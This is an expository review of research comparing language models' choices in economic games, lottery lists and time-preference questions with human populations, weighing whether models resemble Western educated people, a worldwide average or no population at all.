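# Which human population language models' economic choices resemble, across cultures and prompt languages

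## Economic games and how populations differ in them

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can fill in the questionnaires and play the games that economists use to study people. In these short tasks, the model chooses between a sure payment and a gamble, or between money now and more money later, or decides how much of a sum to share with a stranger. Researchers then measure how closely its answers match those of human subjects.

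People in different societies choose differently in the same game. When splitting a sum with an anonymous partner who may refuse the offer, an American student will most likely offer half, while Machiguenga farmers in the Peruvian Amazon offer about a quarter on average. Describing a model's offers as "human-like" therefore doesn't specify which population they resemble.

Most subjects in behavioural research come from societies that researchers call WEIRD: Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic. These populations make up only about 13% of humanity, according to *LLMs Model Non-WEIRD Populations* (González Bonorino, Capra and Pantoja, 2025). A researcher who compares a model with "people" is therefore probably comparing it with this minority, and a good match may not hold for other populations.

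Researchers disagree about which human population language models resemble in their economic choices. Some find that models choose like Western educated people, others that their choices are close to the average of a pooled worldwide sample, and still others that no human population chooses as the models do. Weighing these findings requires knowing the tasks and how people in different places have responded to them.

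### Games about sharing

In the dictator game, one player divides a sum of money and the other must accept the division, so a purely selfish dictator gives nothing. *“Economic man” in cross-cultural perspective* (Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, 2005) summarizes earlier experiments and reports that zero is the most common gift in student samples, while the average is usually between 20% and 30% of the sum.

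The ultimatum game also lets the second player, the responder, reject the offer. If the first player, the proposer, offers $3 of the $10 and the responder accepts, the proposer keeps $7 and the responder gets $3. If the responder rejects the offer, both get nothing. A responder who cared only about money would accept any positive offer, and a proposer who knew this would offer the smallest possible amount. But students most often offer half, and their average offer is between 40% and 45%. They reject offers of 20% about half the time.

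An even split in the ultimatum game can come from a sense of fairness or from caution about rejection. If responders reject a $2 offer out of $10 half the time, the proposer who makes it earns $4 on average, less than the $5 from an even split. The dictator game helps to tell the two motives apart because the recipient cannot reject the offer. Generous ultimatum offers alone are therefore weak evidence that a model puts weight on the other player's payoff.

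In the trust game, the first player sends some of her money to a second player, and the experimenter multiplies it on the way, often by three. If she has $10 and sends $6, the second player receives $18 and may return any amount. If he returns $9, she ends with $13 and he ends with $9. If he returns nothing, she ends with $4 and he ends with $18. The amount she sends measures trust, and the amount he returns measures positive reciprocity, the willingness to repay a kindness.

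The public goods game pits each player's interest against the group's. Four players have $10 each and may put any part of it into a common pot. The experimenter doubles the pot and divides it equally among all four, regardless of who contributed. If everyone contributes everything, each ends with $20. If one player keeps his $10 while the others contribute everything, the $30 pot doubles to $60 and each player gets $15, which leaves the holdout with $25. Each dollar contributed returns only 50 cents to the contributor, so a selfish player gives nothing, and four selfish players each finish with the $10 they started with. In one-shot versions, students contribute 40% to 60% on average, but most give either everything or nothing.

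These games reveal what economists call social preferences, meaning how a player weighs its own gain against other people's payoffs, fairness and reciprocity.

### Lotteries and the coefficient of risk aversion

Lottery choices involve no second player. Suppose a coin flip pays $100 or nothing. Its expected value is $50, and someone who would rather have a sure $40 is risk averse. To put a number on the attitude, economists often assume constant relative risk aversion, a formula for the utility u of a payment x:

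u(x) = x^(1−r) / (1−r)

The coefficient r determines the person's attitude to risk. At r = 0, utility equals the payment, so the person ranks gambles by expected value. Each further dollar adds less utility than the one before if r is above zero, which makes the person risk averse, and more if r is below zero, which makes the person risk seeking. (At r = 1 the formula would divide by zero, so the natural logarithm of x replaces it.) With r = 0.5, utility is twice the square root of x. The coin flip then has an expected utility of half of 20, or 10, which is also the utility of a sure $25. This person would therefore trade the flip, which pays $50 on average, for any sure amount above $25.

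Holt and Laury (2002) introduced a widely used way of finding r in *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects*. They gave subjects a list of ten choices between two lotteries. Option A pays $2.00 or $1.60, and Option B pays $3.85 or $0.10. The prizes stay the same down the list, but the chance of the higher prize rises, so A looks better at the top and B at the bottom. The row where a person switches from A to B is used to estimate their r.

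| Row | Chance of the higher prize, in A and in B | Expected value of A minus that of B | r of a person who first picks B in this row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | $1.17 | below −0.95 |
| 2 | 20% | $0.83 | below −0.95 |
| 3 | 30% | $0.50 | −0.95 to −0.49 |
| 4 | 40% | $0.16 | −0.49 to −0.15 |
| 5 | 50% | −$0.18 | −0.15 to 0.15 |
| 6 | 60% | −$0.51 | 0.15 to 0.41 |
| 7 | 70% | −$0.85 | 0.41 to 0.68 |
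| 8 | 80% | −$1.18 | 0.68 to 0.97 |
| 9 | 90% | −$1.52 | 0.97 to 1.37 |
| 10 | 100% | −$1.85 | above 1.37 |

Someone who cares only about expected value picks A four times and switches to B in row 5, where B becomes the better bet. A person with r = 0.5 switches later. In row 6, A has an expected utility of about 2.71 and B about 2.61, so she stays with A. In row 7 the figures are 2.74 and 2.94, so she switches. The experimenter sees only the switch, which gives a range for r rather than an exact value. Choosing A in row 6 requires an r above 0.41, and choosing B in row 7 requires an r below 0.68. In row 10, A pays a certain $2.00 and B a certain $3.85, so anyone who still picks A has probably misread the task.

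In the first round, 28 of 212 people went back to A after choosing B, so Holt and Laury counted each person's total number of safe choices instead of relying on a single switch. A risk-neutral person would make four safe choices, and about two thirds of subjects made more. Multiplying the prizes by twenty hardly changed behaviour when the prizes were hypothetical, but when Holt and Laury paid the larger prizes in cash, about four fifths of subjects made more than four safe choices.

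This result matters for comparisons with language models because nobody pays them. Their answers are most naturally compared with people's choices about imaginary money, and people are more cautious when they could win large amounts of real money. The result also conflicts with the formula, since if r were constant, multiplying every prize by the same number would not change any choice. Values of r estimated from lists with small prizes and lists with large prizes therefore don't measure quite the same thing, and the formula is still used mainly because it is convenient.

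### Payments now and later

Most people value a payment less the later it comes. The simplest account of this discounting uses a yearly discount factor, usually written δ (delta). If δ is 0.95, a payment due in one year is worth 95% of the same payment today, a payment due in two years is worth 95% of that, and so on.

People often seem to discount a delay that starts now more heavily than an equal delay that starts later, a pattern called present bias. A single discount factor cannot capture this, so economists add a second factor, β (beta), which applies once to every payment that is not immediate. The value today of an amount x due in t years is then β × δ^t × x. A β of 1 means no present bias, and a smaller β means a stronger bias.

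Someone with β = 0.8 and δ = 0.95 who can have $100 today or $120 in a year values the later payment at 0.8 × 0.95 × $120, about $91, so she takes the $100. If both payments come ten years later, β reduces their values equally, and only δ discounts the $120 relative to the $100. The $120 then counts as $114 against $100, so she plans to wait. When the ten years have passed, she will want to take the $100 instead. Someone with β = 1 would never reverse in this way.

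Two answers are enough to separate β from δ. Suppose a person needs at least $125 in one year, or $200 in ten years, to give up $100 today. The two delayed amounts are nine years apart, so δ⁹ = 125/200, which gives a δ of about 0.95. One year of discounting at that rate explains only part of the extra $25 she requires for the first year, and present bias explains the rest, with a β of about 0.84.

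### Ultimatum offers in fifteen small-scale societies

Until the late 1990s, the cross-cultural data on these games came mostly from students and suggested that culture had little effect. Students in Pittsburgh, Ljubljana, Jerusalem, Tokyo and Yogyakarta made much the same ultimatum offers. The Machiguenga results, from 1996, differed, but it was unclear whether this reflected a real difference between populations or a quirk of the fieldwork. To find out, the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who had run the Machiguenga experiment, organized a study with a group of colleagues. Twelve field researchers ran the games in 15 small-scale societies of foragers, herders and small farmers in 12 countries. Players were anonymous to each other, played once, and divided the local equivalent of a day's wages or more.

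*In Search of Homo Economicus* (Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, 2001), the project's first report, put the average ultimatum offer at 26% among the Machiguenga and 58% among the whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia. Averages in industrial societies are close to 44%. The fuller 2005 report repeats the 2001 range in its text, but its table lists the Quichua of Ecuador lowest at 25%, the Machiguenga at 26% and Lamalera at 57%. A more important revision lowers the average for the Aché of Paraguay from 51% to 48%, which leaves Lamalera as the only society where the average offer was hyper-fair, meaning more than half the sum.

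The figures at both ends of the range come from small samples, with 15 pairs of players for the Quichua, 21 for the Machiguenga and 19 for Lamalera. The Lamalera players divided packs of cigarettes because playing for money would have looked like gambling. The exact limits of "the human range" are therefore less certain than the two percentages suggest, but the claim that societies differ does not depend on these three groups, since the rest are spread fairly evenly between them.

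Responders differed even more than proposers. The Tsimane of Bolivia rejected none of 70 offers, though nearly half were at or below 30% of the stake. The Hadza, foragers in Tanzania, rejected 24% of all offers and 43% of those at or below 20%. Among the Au and the Gnau of Papua New Guinea, responders rejected offers above half almost as often as offers below it, which no theory of selfishness predicts and few Western students would do.

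Henrich and colleagues trace these differences to everyday life. In much of New Guinea, a large unrequested gift puts the receiver in debt and in a subordinate position, so refusing one is prudent. Hadza hunters share meat under social pressure and look for ways to avoid it, and they approached the game similarly. Aché hunters leave their kill at the edge of camp for others to find and divide, and nearly all of them offered more than 40%, even though no Aché responder rejected an offer. On this reading, players look for a familiar situation that resembles the unfamiliar game and act as they would there.

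How much people gain from cooperating in production and how far they rely on markets together explained 68% of the variance in average offers across the groups. The Machiguenga, who produce almost everything within the family, score low on cooperation, while the Lamalera hunt whales in canoes that need a dozen people or more. A player's own age, sex and relative wealth barely predicted what they offered.

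The dictator and public goods games have less data but show a similar spread. The most common dictator gift was half among the Orma, who are herders in Kenya, and 10% among the Hadza. No Tsimane dictator gave zero, the most common choice among students. In the public goods game, the Machiguenga contributed 22% on average and none gave everything, while University of Michigan students tested by the same experimenters using the same procedure averaged 43%. The Orma averaged 58%. They immediately recognized the game as a *harambee*, the local collection for a school or a road.

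### Two worldwide surveys

Most comparisons with language models use one of two large, very different surveys, because data from fifteen villages and camps cannot show how whole countries differ.

The Global Preference Survey (GPS), the larger of the two, reached about 80,000 people in 76 countries, which hold roughly 90% of the world's population (Falk, Becker and colleagues, 2018, *Global Evidence on Economic Preferences*). The polling company Gallup ran it as part of its 2012 World Poll, with a nationally representative sample of typically 1,000 people in each country. It measures six traits: patience, risk taking, altruism, trust, positive reciprocity, and negative reciprocity (the willingness to punish unfair treatment even when doing so leaves one worse off).

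Twelve questions cover all six. For risk, respondents choose five times between a sure amount and an even chance of a larger prize or nothing. The sure amount rises or falls after each choice, to narrow down the amount the respondent finds as good as the gamble. Patience is measured the same way, with choices between money today and more money in twelve months. Both measures also include a self-rating from 0 to 10. For altruism, respondents say how much of an unexpected 1,000 euros, or the local equivalent, they would donate to a good cause. Negative reciprocity is measured only by self-ratings, and trust by a single self-rating about whether other people have only the best intentions.

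The survey asks only about hypothetical money. Before running it, Falk and colleagues tested a long list of candidate questions alongside paid experiments and kept those that best predicted what people did in the experiments. Still, saying you would give 200 euros to charity is different from playing a dictator game with a stranger, and a model may do well on one and badly on the other.

Scores are in standard deviations from the world average, which is zero. The regional averages look like this, with the United States, Canada and Australia forming the group that Falk and colleagues call neo-Europe:

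| Region | Patience | Risk taking | Positive reciprocity | Negative reciprocity | Altruism | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western Europe | 0.49 | −0.11 | 0.06 | 0.04 | −0.04 | 0.10 |
| Neo-Europe | 0.73 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.26 | 0.23 |
| Eastern Europe | −0.12 | −0.12 | −0.02 | 0.10 | −0.22 | −0.07 |
| Asia, east and south | 0.00 | −0.10 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| North Africa and Middle East | −0.14 | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.23 |
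| Sub-Saharan Africa | −0.16 | 0.34 | −0.34 | −0.11 | −0.15 | −0.33 |
| South America | −0.21 | −0.03 | −0.08 | −0.16 | −0.05 | −0.10 |

The ten most patient countries are all in Western Europe or the English-speaking world, and patience is especially high in Scandinavia. Other regions are at or below the world average, though China, Japan and South Korea are more patient than their neighbours. The label "Western" is much less useful for the other traits. Western Europeans take fewer risks than the world average, while North Americans and Australians take more, and the two groups are also on opposite sides of the world average in altruism. Patient choices by a language model therefore resemble those of Western populations, but cautious choices could equally resemble those of people in China, Poland or France. All these differences are between averages, and preferences vary far more within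 countries than between them.

Willingness to take risks is highest in sub-Saharan Africa. Separate experiments with 2,939 people in 30 countries, reported by l’Haridon and Vieider (2019) in *All over the map*, gave broadly consistent results. People in poorer countries were, on average, substantially more tolerant of risk than those in rich ones.

The other survey, the International Test on Risk Attitudes (INTRA), covered lotteries, losses and delayed payments in 53 countries. Its organizers worked through universities, including Fudan in Shanghai, Ibadan in Nigeria, the Universidad de los Andes in Colombia and Princeton. In *Estimating cumulative prospect theory parameters from an international survey*, the organizers Rieger, Wang and Hens (2017) acknowledge that the sample leans heavily towards the young, and Falk and colleagues group the INTRA data with student and other convenience samples.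 An INTRA average for Tanzania therefore describes people within reach of the University of Dar es Salaam, mostly students, and is weak evidence about Tanzanian farmers. INTRA's respondents are more educated than their compatriots, and probably more alike across countries than the general populations are.

INTRA is still useful for the patterns it found in every country. *Risk Preferences Around the World* (Rieger, Wang and Hens, 2015) reports that the average respondent in each of the 53 countries was risk averse about gains and risk seeking about losses. For example, they would take a sure $50 over an even chance of $100, but would gamble to avoid a sure loss of $50. (The formula with r covers only gains.) The strength of the aversion varied by country. *How time preferences differ* (Wang, Rieger and Hens, 2016) found that people in every country discounted the near future more steeply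 than the far future, which is the pattern that a β below 1 describes.

These findings are too uniform across countries to show which one a model resembles, since a model that avoids risky gains would match all of them. But a model that gambled on gains or had no present bias would differ from the average respondent in every country surveyed, and researchers have since put the INTRA questions to language models with this possibility in mind.

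The two surveys, INTRA and GPS, only partly agree on how patient countries are. INTRA respondents choose between a payment now and a larger one a month later, and a country's score is the share who wait. *Universal time preference* (Rieger, Wang and Hens, 2021) reports a correlation of 0.63 between this share and GPS patience across the 40 countries in both surveys. This suggests that the surveys measure a common trait, but the correlation is weak enough that the country nearest to a model's answers could depend on which survey is used.

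### Three ways to test a model

Researchers put these tasks to language models in three ways. The simplest is to record default choices, which are the choices a model makes when the prompt (the text it receives) names no country, culture or personal profile. The experimenter describes the game, asks for a decision, and repeats the request many times, because a model's answers vary from one run to the next. Default choices are the most direct evidence of which population a model resembles. However, the spread of answers across runs of one model is closer to one person's inconsistency than to the differences among many people, so comparing it with the spread of a human population can mislead.

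A persona prompt instructs a model to answer as a described person, and researchers then test whether its choices shift to match those of such people. González Bonorino and colleagues did this with ChatGPT 3.5 and six small-scale societies, including the Hadza, the Machiguenga and the Orma. They collected web pages about each society, had a language model condense them into a cultural profile, and told ChatGPT to respond as a representative member. It then answered yes or no to every split from 0% to 100% in ten-point steps, 100 times over. Human proposers in the field had each named a single offer, so the two datasets are not exactly comparable.

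The same experiment shows how easy it is to confuse the two tests. Alongside the six personas, González Bonorino and colleagues ran ChatGPT with no profile and labelled the result the WEIRD benchmark. But the label isn't evidence that the default is Western, which is one of the claims in dispute. The two tests can also give different results. A model might choose like a Dutch student by default and still imitate a Machiguenga farmer well on request, or its default might match the world average while every persona it plays is a caricature.

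The remaining test changes only the prompt language, say from English to Chinese, without adding a nationality. If a model had learned habits of choice with each language, its answers in Chinese should move towards those of Chinese speakers. *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (2025) combined a version of this test with personas. It had OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-mini answer as respondents from Sydney, Dhaka, Hong Kong and Nanjing, and compared their choices with the human data using r. For Hong Kong and Nanjing, it ran the models in both Chinese and English. Both models came closer to the human answers in English, although Chinese was nearer to the respondents' daily language. So changing the language can alter a model's choices without making them more like those of the people who speak it.

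## The case for a Western, educated population

Language models might be expected to choose like WEIRD people because WEIRD people wrote a disproportionate share of the text they learn from. Developers first train a model to predict the next word in an enormous body of writing, much of it from the internet, and about 3.6 billion people, almost half of humanity, had no internet access in 2023. People outside WEIRD societies are also less likely to be literate, and AI companies find it harder to collect what they do write. If models pick up habits of choice from their text, most of those habits should be Western. Atari, Xue and colleagues (2023), in *Which Humans?*, call this "WEIRD in, WEIRD out". They don't expect larger models to be less skewed, because more text from the same writers is no more diverse.

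After this first stage, companies write guidelines for how the model should behave, pay people to rate its answers, and train it to favour the answers that score well. Societies disagree about what is harmful or offensive, so the people who write the guidelines and rate the answers add their own norms. A model asked to split $10 with a stranger would then draw on mostly Western writing and on one company's idea of decent behaviour.

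The argument about raters is weaker than the argument about text. Companies recruit many of their raters in Africa, as *Artificial Finance* (Erdem and Ashok, 2025) points out, and hundreds of Kenyans labelled toxic text for OpenAI. A Kenyan rater may apply an American rulebook or her own judgement, and outsiders can't tell which shapes the model. Atari and colleagues also acknowledge that training a model to avoid harmful content could make it less like people anywhere, since people do say harmful things.

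Atari and colleagues drew their evidence from the World Values Survey, which asks people about religion, politics, trust and family. They put its questions to OpenAI's GPT, 1,000 times each, and compared the answers with those of 94,278 people in 65 nations. The similarity between the model's answers and a nation's average answers fell as the nation's cultural distance from the United States grew, with a correlation of −0.70 across the 49 nations that had a distance score. Similarity also rose with GDP per capita (a correlation of 0.85), so a nation's wealth may matter as much as whether it is Western. The model was still an outlier on values, though its nearest neighbours were mostly WEIRD. In a separate test of thinking style, it chose which two of three things, such as shampoo, hair and beard, belong together, and its answers were closest to those of people from the Netherlands, Finland,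 Sweden and Ireland. These tasks measured stated values and ways of sorting words, not economic choices such as dividing money or waiting for it.

If the training text is responsible, models trained on different text should give different answers. *Should LLMs be WEIRD?* (Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia, 2025) tested five models on questions from the same survey and found that GPT-3.5 came closest to WEIRD countries and BLOOM was furthest from them. This order is expected because BLOOM was built to handle many languages, but the two models also differ in many other ways.

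### Resembling a population and predicting it

People often confuse two claims about WEIRD bias. The first is that a model's default choices resemble those of WEIRD people. The second is that, when prompted to predict what people in a given country would choose, the model is more accurate for WEIRD countries than for others.

A model could resemble WEIRD people in its own choices without being able to predict theirs, or the reverse. For example, a model trained on many American laboratory studies might accurately predict which gambles American students will take but, unlike the students, always choose the gamble with the higher expected value itself.

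Much of the recent evidence supports only the prediction claim. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) reports that models simulate people from Australia, North America and Europe more accurately than people from Egypt, Jordan or Iraq, and that for most model families accuracy rises with GDP per capita. *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (2026) also found that models were more accurate for richer countries, though national wealth explained only 11% to 27% of the variation in their errors.

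There is also some evidence that alignment training, the later stage that tunes a model towards preferred answers, contributes. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026) examines how much of the real spread of opinion within a country remains when a model plays that country's citizens. In a model with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), alignment training widened the gap between WEIRD countries and the rest. Afterwards the model kept 0.70 to 0.87 of the human spread for WEIRD countries and 0.11 to 0.60 for others. But in a family of Qwen models with 9 billion parameters, the gap stayed small at every stage of training, so the effect isn't general.

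Evidence for resemblance is harder to find, partly because the two claims are sometimes difficult to distinguish. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) reports that when researchers asked models to answer as a "typical person", the answers fell among the values of Catholic Europe. That prompt names no country, but it still asks the model to guess how someone else would answer.

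Something similar may happen even when the prompt only asks for a choice. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025) includes an exchange in which a model was asked how it had arrived at its answer about delayed payments. It replied that it had no preferences of its own, and that it had estimated a discount rate "commonly observed in such experiments" and worked out where a person would switch. Models' accounts of their own workings are not very reliable. But if this one is roughly right, the default choice was a prediction about people in general, based on research whose subjects are mostly WEIRD. A model could then resemble Western students because its training data included studies of them, regardless of what it learned from ordinary Western writing.

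### What the resemblance claim implies for games

The claim of resemblance has to be checked against measured human choices. A model that chose like Western students would most often give nothing in the dictator game, would give 20% to 30% on average, and would reject about half of all 20% offers in the ultimatum game. It would also be more patient than most of the world, as Western Europeans, North Americans and Australians are in the Global Preference Survey.

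The dictator game already seems to count against the claim, because most of the models that Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) tested favoured equal splits. Patience is a fairer test, because a patient model would at least differ from most other populations. However, a model far more patient than Western people would fail to resemble them, just as an impatient one would.

### The hyperbolic rule and the Kirby questionnaire

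Psychologists often describe impatience with a hyperbolic rule, which has a single parameter, k:

V = A / (1 + kD)

A is the payment, D is the delay in days, and V is what the delayed payment is worth to the person today. If k is zero, the delay doesn't reduce the payment's value. A larger k means the person discounts more steeply, and a payment loses half its value after 1/k days.

At k = 0.013, a payment of $100 due in 100 days is worth 100 / (1 + 1.3), or about $43, which is 57% less than its full value. If it is due in 200 days, it is worth about $28, which is only 36% less than $43. With a constant discount factor, the percentage drop would be the same for each 100 days. The hyperbolic rule therefore includes the heavy discounting of the near future that economists represent with β.

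The Monetary Choice Questionnaire, developed by the psychologist Kris Kirby and colleagues, estimates k from 27 choices between a smaller amount today and a larger amount later. One item offers $31 today or $85 in seven days. Someone whose k is (85/31 − 1) / 7, or about 0.25, would find the two options equally attractive, and anyone with a lower k should wait. Each item has its own break-even k, and the researcher assigns the person the k that fits the most answers.

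In June 2026, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, gave the questionnaire to two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, and to a Claude and a Gemini model. They compared the results with those of Kirby's heroin patients and his control group, who did not use drugs. They also tested the Qwen3 models by keeping today's amount and the delay fixed and varying the later amount until the answer changed. The last column of the table applies the hyperbolic rule to each k.

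| Who chose | Method | k | Value today of $100 due in 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heroin patients | Questionnaire | 0.025 | $29 |
| Human controls | Questionnaire | 0.013 | $43 |
| Qwen3-4B | Questionnaire | 0.0025 | $80 |
| Qwen3-8B, Claude, Gemini | Questionnaire | 0.0016 | $86 |
| Qwen3-4B | Varying the later amount | 0.018 (median) | $36 |
| Qwen3-8B | Varying the later amount | 0.057 (median) | $15 |

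On the questionnaire, the models are far more patient than the controls. Offered $50 today or $100 in 100 days, a typical control would take the $50, while Qwen3-4B, whose score makes the later payment worth $80 today, would choose the $100. Three different models have the same score, which is less surprising because the scoring allows only a limited set of values for k.

None of these were strictly default choices. The prompt for the Qwen3 models described a 35-year-old with a stable job and average finances, which may well have encouraged patience. The human figure comes from the comparison group in an American study of addiction, so it is not a worldwide standard. According to *Why wait?* (2026), human discount rates are hard to determine from people's answers and only weakly predict what people do outside the laboratory.

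The last two rows show a larger problem. When Rios-Sialer and colleagues varied the later amount, the same two models were *less* patient than the human controls. Qwen3-8B flipped on only 8 of the 27 items, so its median is not very informative, but Qwen3-4B flipped on 26. With a short passage of reasoning before each answer, Qwen3-4B chose $31 today over $620 in a week, and the reasoning mentioned the usefulness of having money immediately. It is hard to think of a population that would do that. These small models don't seem to have a stable level of patience that could match any population's.

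### Patience in larger and newer models

Larger models choose more consistently, and most are even more patient. *EconEvals* (2025), a set of tests of economic decision-making, asked 16 models to choose for a user between $100 now and a larger sum after a month, six months, a year or five years. It then fitted an annual interest rate to each model's choices. The rates ranged from 3.8% for GPT-5 mini to 11.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with GPT-5 at 4.9%, Claude 4.5 Opus at 5.3% and Gemini 3 Pro Preview at 11.3%. At these rates, $100 due in 100 days is worth $97 to $99 today, compared with $43 for Kirby's controls. All the models except Gemini 1.5 Pro were fairly consistent across choices.

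The test can't measure a rate above 20%. Someone with the controls' k would want about $340 in six months to give up $100 today, but the most the test offers for that delay is $115. Every model scored well below this ceiling, so it doesn't explain their patience. The wording might, because a model choosing for a user is close to giving financial advice, and good advice about a safe payment due in a year is to compare it with what a bank would pay.

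Erdem and Ashok's comparison of models with whole countries removes that worry, because the models answered for themselves. Its overall result contradicts that of Atari and colleagues. The study put the INTRA questions to models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek in 2025. One question asks how large a payment in a year would have to be to match $100 now. The median answer among the models was $105, and none was above $110. The median across all 60 entries in the table, 53 of them countries, was $200. Both β and δ were higher for the models than for almost every country, including the Western ones.

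In some tests, models choose much less consistently. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) varied the delay and the extra payment for waiting. A consistent chooser should become more willing to wait as the extra payment rises and less willing as the delay grows. Most of the models, including several that reason before they answer, did not follow this pattern.

*A Global View of How LLMs Value Human Time* (He, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) reports tests, begun in May 2026, in which five of the newest models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V4 Pro, decided how much money would justify an hour in a waiting room for users in 193 countries. The average across models was $12.20 for Europeans and $7.50 for Africans. The models seem to have based the amount on local earnings. Average income explained more than 80% of the variation between countries in two Chinese models, DeepSeek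 V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, while human patience scores explained less than 30% in every model. If the models had followed survey data on national patience, the amounts should have been lower for Europeans, who are more patient. The experiment can't show what the models do by default, because every prompt named a country. Three of the five models also changed their amounts a lot when the researchers reworded the prompt.

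On most of these measures, the models' patience differs from the world average in the same direction as that of rich Western countries, but by much more. On balance, this weakens the claim that the models' default choices resemble those of WEIRD people. It doesn't affect the claim about prediction, since a model can predict Americans' choices well without making similar choices itself.

A defender could reply that the training text overrepresents Westerners who write about savings accounts and index funds, and that such people might really ask for $105. Patience varies more within countries than between them, so a Western subgroup this patient may exist, but checking would require data on that subgroup rather than national averages. The reply also concedes that the models resemble personal-finance writers rather than WEIRD populations. And it is hard to distinguish from a simpler explanation,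 that the models compare each offer with an ordinary interest rate, a rule they could learn from a textbook in any language. Survey questions about religion or family can't be answered with such a calculation, which may be why the models' answers to them look more Western than their choices about money do.

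## The case for a worldwide average

Even if a model doesn't choose like Western people in particular, it might choose like people in general. This view goes back to Mei, Xie and colleagues' *A Turing Test* (2023), published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2024. They had ChatGPT play six economic games and compared its choices with those of 88,595 people in 59 countries. They reported that the choices of GPT-4, the better model, were statistically indistinguishable from those of a random person in this pool.

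### Two versions of ChatGPT and 88,595 people

Mei and colleagues tested the March 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, usually having them play each role 30 times in separate sessions. They gave the models the same instructions as the human players, without specifying a country or personal profile, so the results show the models' default choices.

Four of the games were the dictator, ultimatum, trust and public goods games. The fifth, the bomb risk game, measures attitudes to risk. A player chooses how many of 100 boxes to open and earns a point for each, but one box hides a bomb, and opening that box loses all the points. Someone who opens n boxes avoids the bomb with probability (100 − n)/100, so the expected score is n(100 − n)/100. That is 25 points for 50 boxes and 21 for either 30 or 70. A risk-neutral player opens 50 boxes, and a risk-averse player opens fewer.

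The sixth game was the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. They get $400 each if both cooperate and $300 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $700 and the other player gets nothing. Defecting pays more whatever the other player does, but both players earn more if they both cooperate than if they both defect.

The table gives averages unless otherwise noted. For the trust and public goods games, the averages are derived from the payoffs that Mei and colleagues report.

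| Decision | People | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictator: gift out of $100 | $26 | $50 every time | $35 |
| Ultimatum: offer out of $100 | most often $50 | $50 every time | $45 |
| Ultimatum: smallest offer the responder would accept | most often about $50 | mostly $1 or $50 | $33 |
| Trust: amount invested out of $100 | $44 | $46 | $36 |
| Trust: amount returned out of $150 | $59 | $89 | $113 |
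| Public goods: contribution out of $20 | $9 | $10 | $11 |
| Bomb risk: boxes opened out of 100 | most often 50 | 58 | 40 |
| Prisoner's dilemma: cooperated in the first round | 45% | 92% | 77% |

As dictator, GPT-4 gave nearly twice as much as the average person, and it cooperated about twice as often. Neither model ever gave nothing as dictator, returned nothing in the trust game or contributed nothing to the common pot, though many people did. Mei and colleagues acknowledge that the models' choices often differ from the human average, usually by being more altruistic and cooperative. "Worldwide average" therefore only loosely describes their finding that GPT-4's choices are common among people.

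They also looked for a goal that would explain the choices, assuming that a player maximizes b × own payoff + (1 − b) × partner's payoff. A player with a b of 1 is purely selfish, and one with a b of 0.5 cares only about the total payoff. Across the games, 0.5 best fitted both models' choices, and 0.6 best fitted people's.

This formula can't explain GPT-4's behaviour as dictator, because every split of $100 has the same total. Mei and colleagues therefore tried a second version, which takes the square root of each payoff, adds the roots using the same weights, and squares the sum. With b at 0.5, an even split is worth 50 and keeping everything is worth 25, so the player prefers to share equally. Both formulas fit people less well, because people differ so much from one another.

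The human players were mostly college and high school students who used MobLab Classroom, a platform for economics experiments, between 2015 and 2023. They came from 59 countries, but very unevenly. Of the 15,236 game sessions, two thirds took place in the United States (8,687) or Canada (1,472). Poland had 1,209 and China 577. None of the twenty countries with the most sessions is in Africa or South Asia. Mei and colleagues do not compare the models with players from individual countries. They list the reliance on students as a limitation.

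The average human gift of $26 falls within the 20% to 30% that Henrich and colleagues reported for student dictators. A close match with this pool would therefore support the Western view almost as strongly as the worldwide one.

### How the behavioural Turing test works

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed to test a machine by whether an interrogator could tell it from a human being. Mei and colleagues replace the conversation with choices in games, and the interrogator with a calculation:

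1. Draw one of the model's choices in a game at random, and one human choice in the same game.
2. Look up how common each choice is among the human players.
3. The model wins if its choice is the more common one, loses if the human's is, and ties if they are equally common, which usually means that the two choices are the same.
4. Repeat the draw 10,000 times.

When both choices come from people, each side should win equally often. Averaged over all the games, one human player beat another in 39.5% of draws, lost in 39.5% and tied in the rest. GPT-3.5 won 30.0% and lost 45.3%, so it failed. GPT-4 passed, with these results:

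| Decision | GPT-4 won | Tied | GPT-4 lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictator | 45.6% | 20.6% | 33.9% |
| Ultimatum, offer | 66.1% | 33.9% | 0% |
| Ultimatum, smallest acceptable offer | 38.8% | 18.6% | 42.6% |
| Trust, amount invested | 24.8% | 10.0% | 65.2% |
| Trust, amount returned | 53.0% | 18.6% | 28.4% |
| Public goods | 63.4% | 20.6% | 15.9% |
| Bomb risk | 66.0% | 18.5% | 15.5% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3.8% | 45.9% | 50.3% |
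| Average | 45.2% | 23.5% | 31.3% |

These results depend little on how close GPT-4 was to the human average. As an investor in the trust game, it was only about $2 away from the average but lost heavily, because it generally invested half while people tended towards the extremes. As dictator, it was $24 away but won more often than it lost, because people who gave amounts other than $50 were spread over many values, most of them rarer than $50.

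The test also rewards a model for always making the same choice. Suppose 50% of people in a game choose A, 30% choose B and 20% choose C. A model that always picks A ties when the human also picked A, which is half the time, and wins the other half.

A model that reproduced the human shares exactly would score lower than the model with no variety. It would win 31% of the time (25% by drawing A against B or C, and 6% by drawing B against C), lose 31% and tie 38%, the same as a random person would.

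In the ultimatum game, GPT-4 offered $50 every time. It never lost a comparison with a human player, because $50 was the most common human offer. It tied with the roughly one third of players who also offered exactly $50. The other two thirds offered different amounts.

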